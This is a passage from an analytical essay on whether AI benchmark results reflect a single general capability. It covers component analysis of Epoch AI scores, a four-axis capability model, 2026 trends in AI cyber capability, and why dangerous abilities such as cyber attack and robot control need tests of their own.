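Principal component analysis can identify departures that several benchmarks share. In Epoch AI's data, the first component accounts for about half the variance, less than the 75% or so implied by the median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The component analysis used only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Such models differ less in general ability, which probably explains the gap.

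The second component has these weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
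| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

The five models with the highest values on the component are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest values are all from OpenAI and include both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini, so the component seems to reflect something about the developer rather than how strong a model is.

Removing the first component forces some of the remaining weights to be negative, much as it produced most of Krakauer's negative correlations. The negative weights are therefore not evidence that training a model to use computers harms its mathematics. A model that was average at mathematics and excellent at computer use would get a high value even if there were no trade-off between the two.

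The component is also only borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and many of the scores behind it are estimates. Epoch AI replaced each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models. If a Claude model had no score on OSWorld, those similar models may well have been other Claude models, and the estimate would have reflected their strengths. An apparent pattern across Claude models could therefore rest on only a few real scores.

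A later analysis gives the pattern better support. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a method that keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and recalculates a model's capability from benchmarks in one subject. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a Math ECI of 160 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Using this method, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's advantage in software engineering had lasted through most generations, while its weakness in mathematics was shrinking and was less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

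### A model with four axes

In September 2026, a research group extended the ECI from one dimension to four. Each model has a level θ on each of four skills, and each benchmark has a loading λ on each skill. The expected score is then roughly

$$c_b + \frac{1 - c_b}{1 + e^{-(\lambda_{b1}\theta_{m1} + \lambda_{b2}\theta_{m2} + \lambda_{b3}\theta_{m3} + \lambda_{b4}\theta_{m4} - D_b)}}$$

where *c*<sub>b</sub> is the score from guessing and *D*<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty. Because the formula adds the skills together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

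The group named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each one:

- fluid intelligence, for abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI
- scientific knowledge and reasoning, for tests such as GPQA and FrontierMath
- agentic capabilities, for long tasks such as software repair and freelance work
- older question answering, for largely saturated tests such as BoolQ

Adding human test takers was the main reason for using more than one axis. Average people score 77% on ARC-AGI and nearly 100% on VPCT, two benchmarks on which many models do poorly. But highly skilled people score 22% on GPQA Diamond questions outside their field, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while the best model in the data scores 95%. A single index can't rank people above models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions.

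The researchers compared versions by summing the log probabilities that each version gave to withheld scores. The version with four axes beat the one-axis version by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33, and the three-axis version by 191. This is strong evidence that one dimension is too few for this dataset. But the dataset includes the human groups, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain would remain with language models alone.

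The choice of axes is less certain than the improvement in fit over a single axis. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six per test taker, and without extra assumptions, repeated fits produced two different sets of axes. The group therefore required better-qualified people to be at least as good on every skill, and assumed that each new release in a model family was likely to improve on the last. These assumptions mainly determine which four skills the analysis finds. They improved the fit by only about 107, so most of the advantage over a single axis doesn't depend on them.

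Where scores are scarce, assuming that each release improves on the last also makes a model family's skills more likely to appear to rise together. The result is therefore poor evidence about whether elicitation raises several abilities at once. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently.

The axis for older question answering partly separates old tests from new ones, because the eight benchmarks that define it most purely have no results for models released after mid-2024. It may therefore not represent an ability at all.

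### Cyber capability in 2026

Cybersecurity is the clearest recent candidate for a safety-relevant ability that departs from the general factor. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's cyber time horizon, the length of cyber task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that these horizons were doubling every 8 months, and that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

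Over the same period, Epoch AI's general index kept rising by about 14 points a year. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored less than 2 points above a straight line through the index's frontier scores, and in June, Claude Fable 5 scored within 1 point of that line.

Some of the contrast arises because cyber time horizons are measured by how fast they double, while the general index rises in a straight line. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to AISI's estimate of 4.7 months. We would therefore expect steady general progress to produce fast doubling in cyber horizons.

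The scale doesn't explain why the two newest models exceeded the 4.7-month trend. AISI can't tell by how much, because its test suite is too easy for them. Only six of its tasks take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task. Without that limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. A few unusually easy tasks among the six could also have exaggerated the jump.

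Epoch AI avoided the difference in scale by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index like the ECI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend in that index (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5).

Epoch AI scales each subject's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the cyber index can reveal a sudden jump in cyber capability but not whether it improves faster in the long run. At 14 points a year, 7 months of progress is about 8 points. That would raise a score from 50% to about 85% on a benchmark where scores climb as steeply with the index as they do on ARC-AGI.

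**General strength.** Mythos Preview may have been much stronger overall. Epoch AI's table of general scores doesn't include it, so we can't calculate the residual directly, but we can make a rough estimate from the general score of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released two months later. If Mythos Preview was no stronger overall than Fable 5, it was at most 3 points above the general trend in April, which is a lead of about two and a half months. A 7-month lead in cyber would then be a real departure, though a 3-month lead, the bottom of the interval, would barely exceed its general lead.

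In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Mythos does not break the trend once we account for its larger size. Size could explain a general gain, but not why cyber ability would improve more than other abilities.

Developers have good reasons to train models specifically for security work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI offers a separate GPT-6 Cyber model to approved customers. This is consistent with targeted training, but a security version could also differ mainly in refusing fewer requests. Neither AISI nor Epoch AI has evidence about what Anthropic trained Mythos Preview to do.

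A comparison between two checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training) would be more informative. Epoch AI found that an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber capability, while the April version was much stronger. If researchers had general benchmark scores for both, they could check whether the later training raised all abilities or mostly cyber capability.

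Cyber capability may consist of several abilities. Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploit development (turning a known weakness into a working attack), but the evidence on finding new weaknesses is less clear. In May 2026, reports of serious vulnerabilities among 21 organizations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage to look for them. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited code library, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

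In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US congressional subcommittee that cyber capabilities had followed long-standing trends, with no sudden jump. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. One of his main examples is a forecast that models would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by early 2026. Leading models scored around 80% at that time, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%. The benchmark tests software repair rather than cyber capabilities, and scores were already too close to the maximum to reveal a large jump.

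GLM-5.2, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, gives better evidence that cyber ability usually follows general capability. AISI found that it matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks and the older Claude Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 scores 152.0 on Epoch AI's general index, between Opus 4.5 (150.0) and Opus 4.6 (155.0), so its cyber results are close to what its general level predicts.

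Mythos Preview probably departed from the general trend, mainly in exploit development. The case that GPT-5.5 did too is weak, because its lead in cyber was small and GPT-5.5 Pro was also slightly ahead of the trend in general capability.

### Specialties that disappear

Many apparent specialties shrink when researchers collect more data, because the models that most exceed their predicted scores are also the most likely to have been lucky. If noise accounts for half the variance in residuals, a model that scores 20 points above its prediction will score about 10 points above it, on average, on a new test of the same ability.

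Several of the departures described earlier could disappear in this way. The trade-off between soft reasoning and instruction following on the Open LLM Leaderboard varied widely between samples of questions. Krakauer found that the first component fell over time, but the last period included only four models.

Claude no longer shows its earlier weakness in mathematics. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on that tier, though Epoch AI has since revised the problems.

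The general index, ECI, now predicts Claude's performance in mathematics well. Fable 5's ECI is 3.8 points higher than GPT-5.5's. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a lead of that size would raise a score of 75% to 87%, almost exactly what Fable 5 achieved. Its higher general capability is therefore enough to explain its lead in mathematics.

A specialty that disappears may still have been real. Claude's earlier weakness in mathematics appeared in both the second component and the Math ECI, and Anthropic may have removed it by training its models on more mathematics. A general factor that looks stable over several years can hide large differences that each last only a few months. More data doesn't remove every specialty, since Claude's advantage in software engineering has persisted as Epoch AI added models and benchmarks.

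### Why dangerous abilities need tests of their own

A general factor can explain most of the variance in a set of benchmarks and still not measure an important ability at all. Suppose there are 20 benchmarks and every pair correlates at 0.8. The first principal component accounts for 81% of the variance. If we replace one benchmark with a test of a dangerous ability that is uncorrelated with the others, the first component still accounts for 77%. Parallel analysis finds one factor in both cases.

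Factor analysis can also miss an important ability if nearly all models have it or nearly all still lack it. The ADeLe Team, which is developing an alternative to factor analysis, points out that such an ability produces no variance between models.

Robot control may be a recent example. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores for three models on a programming benchmark and on RoboDojo, which uses a simulated two-armed robot.

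| Model | FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | RoboDojo (robot control) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 29.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | 64.9% |

The other two models differed by only 2 points on RoboDojo, so before Fable 5.2 the benchmark would have done little to distinguish them.

We can test whether a single dimension fits these scores without knowing either benchmark's slope. In the ECI's formula, the log-odds of success rise linearly with capability, so a model whose log-odds are halfway between two others' on one benchmark should be halfway between them on every benchmark. On this scale, GPT-6 Astra is 66% of the way from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 in programming but only 7% of the way in robot control.

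Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 controls robots better even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained on. If so, one ability can change a lot without a developer targeting that exact task, and a general score would be of little use in predicting the change. Anthropic chose which results to announce, so this case is probably more extreme than usual.

The ADeLe Team proposes choosing the abilities in advance. Its method rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of several subjects, and builds a profile of each model from its answers. For 15 models up to OpenAI's o1, these profiles separated successes from failures on unfamiliar tasks with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.85. The choice of abilities doesn't depend on differences between models, but the list can still omit an ability that nobody expected.

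For known risks, direct tests are safer than predictions from a general index. The tests also have to be hard enough to measure the newest models, and AISI's short cyber tasks no longer are. AISI is building harder simulated networks with active defenses. It had already published results for an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview when a later one solved one of AISI's existing networks in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Testing each model once before release can therefore miss a large gain.
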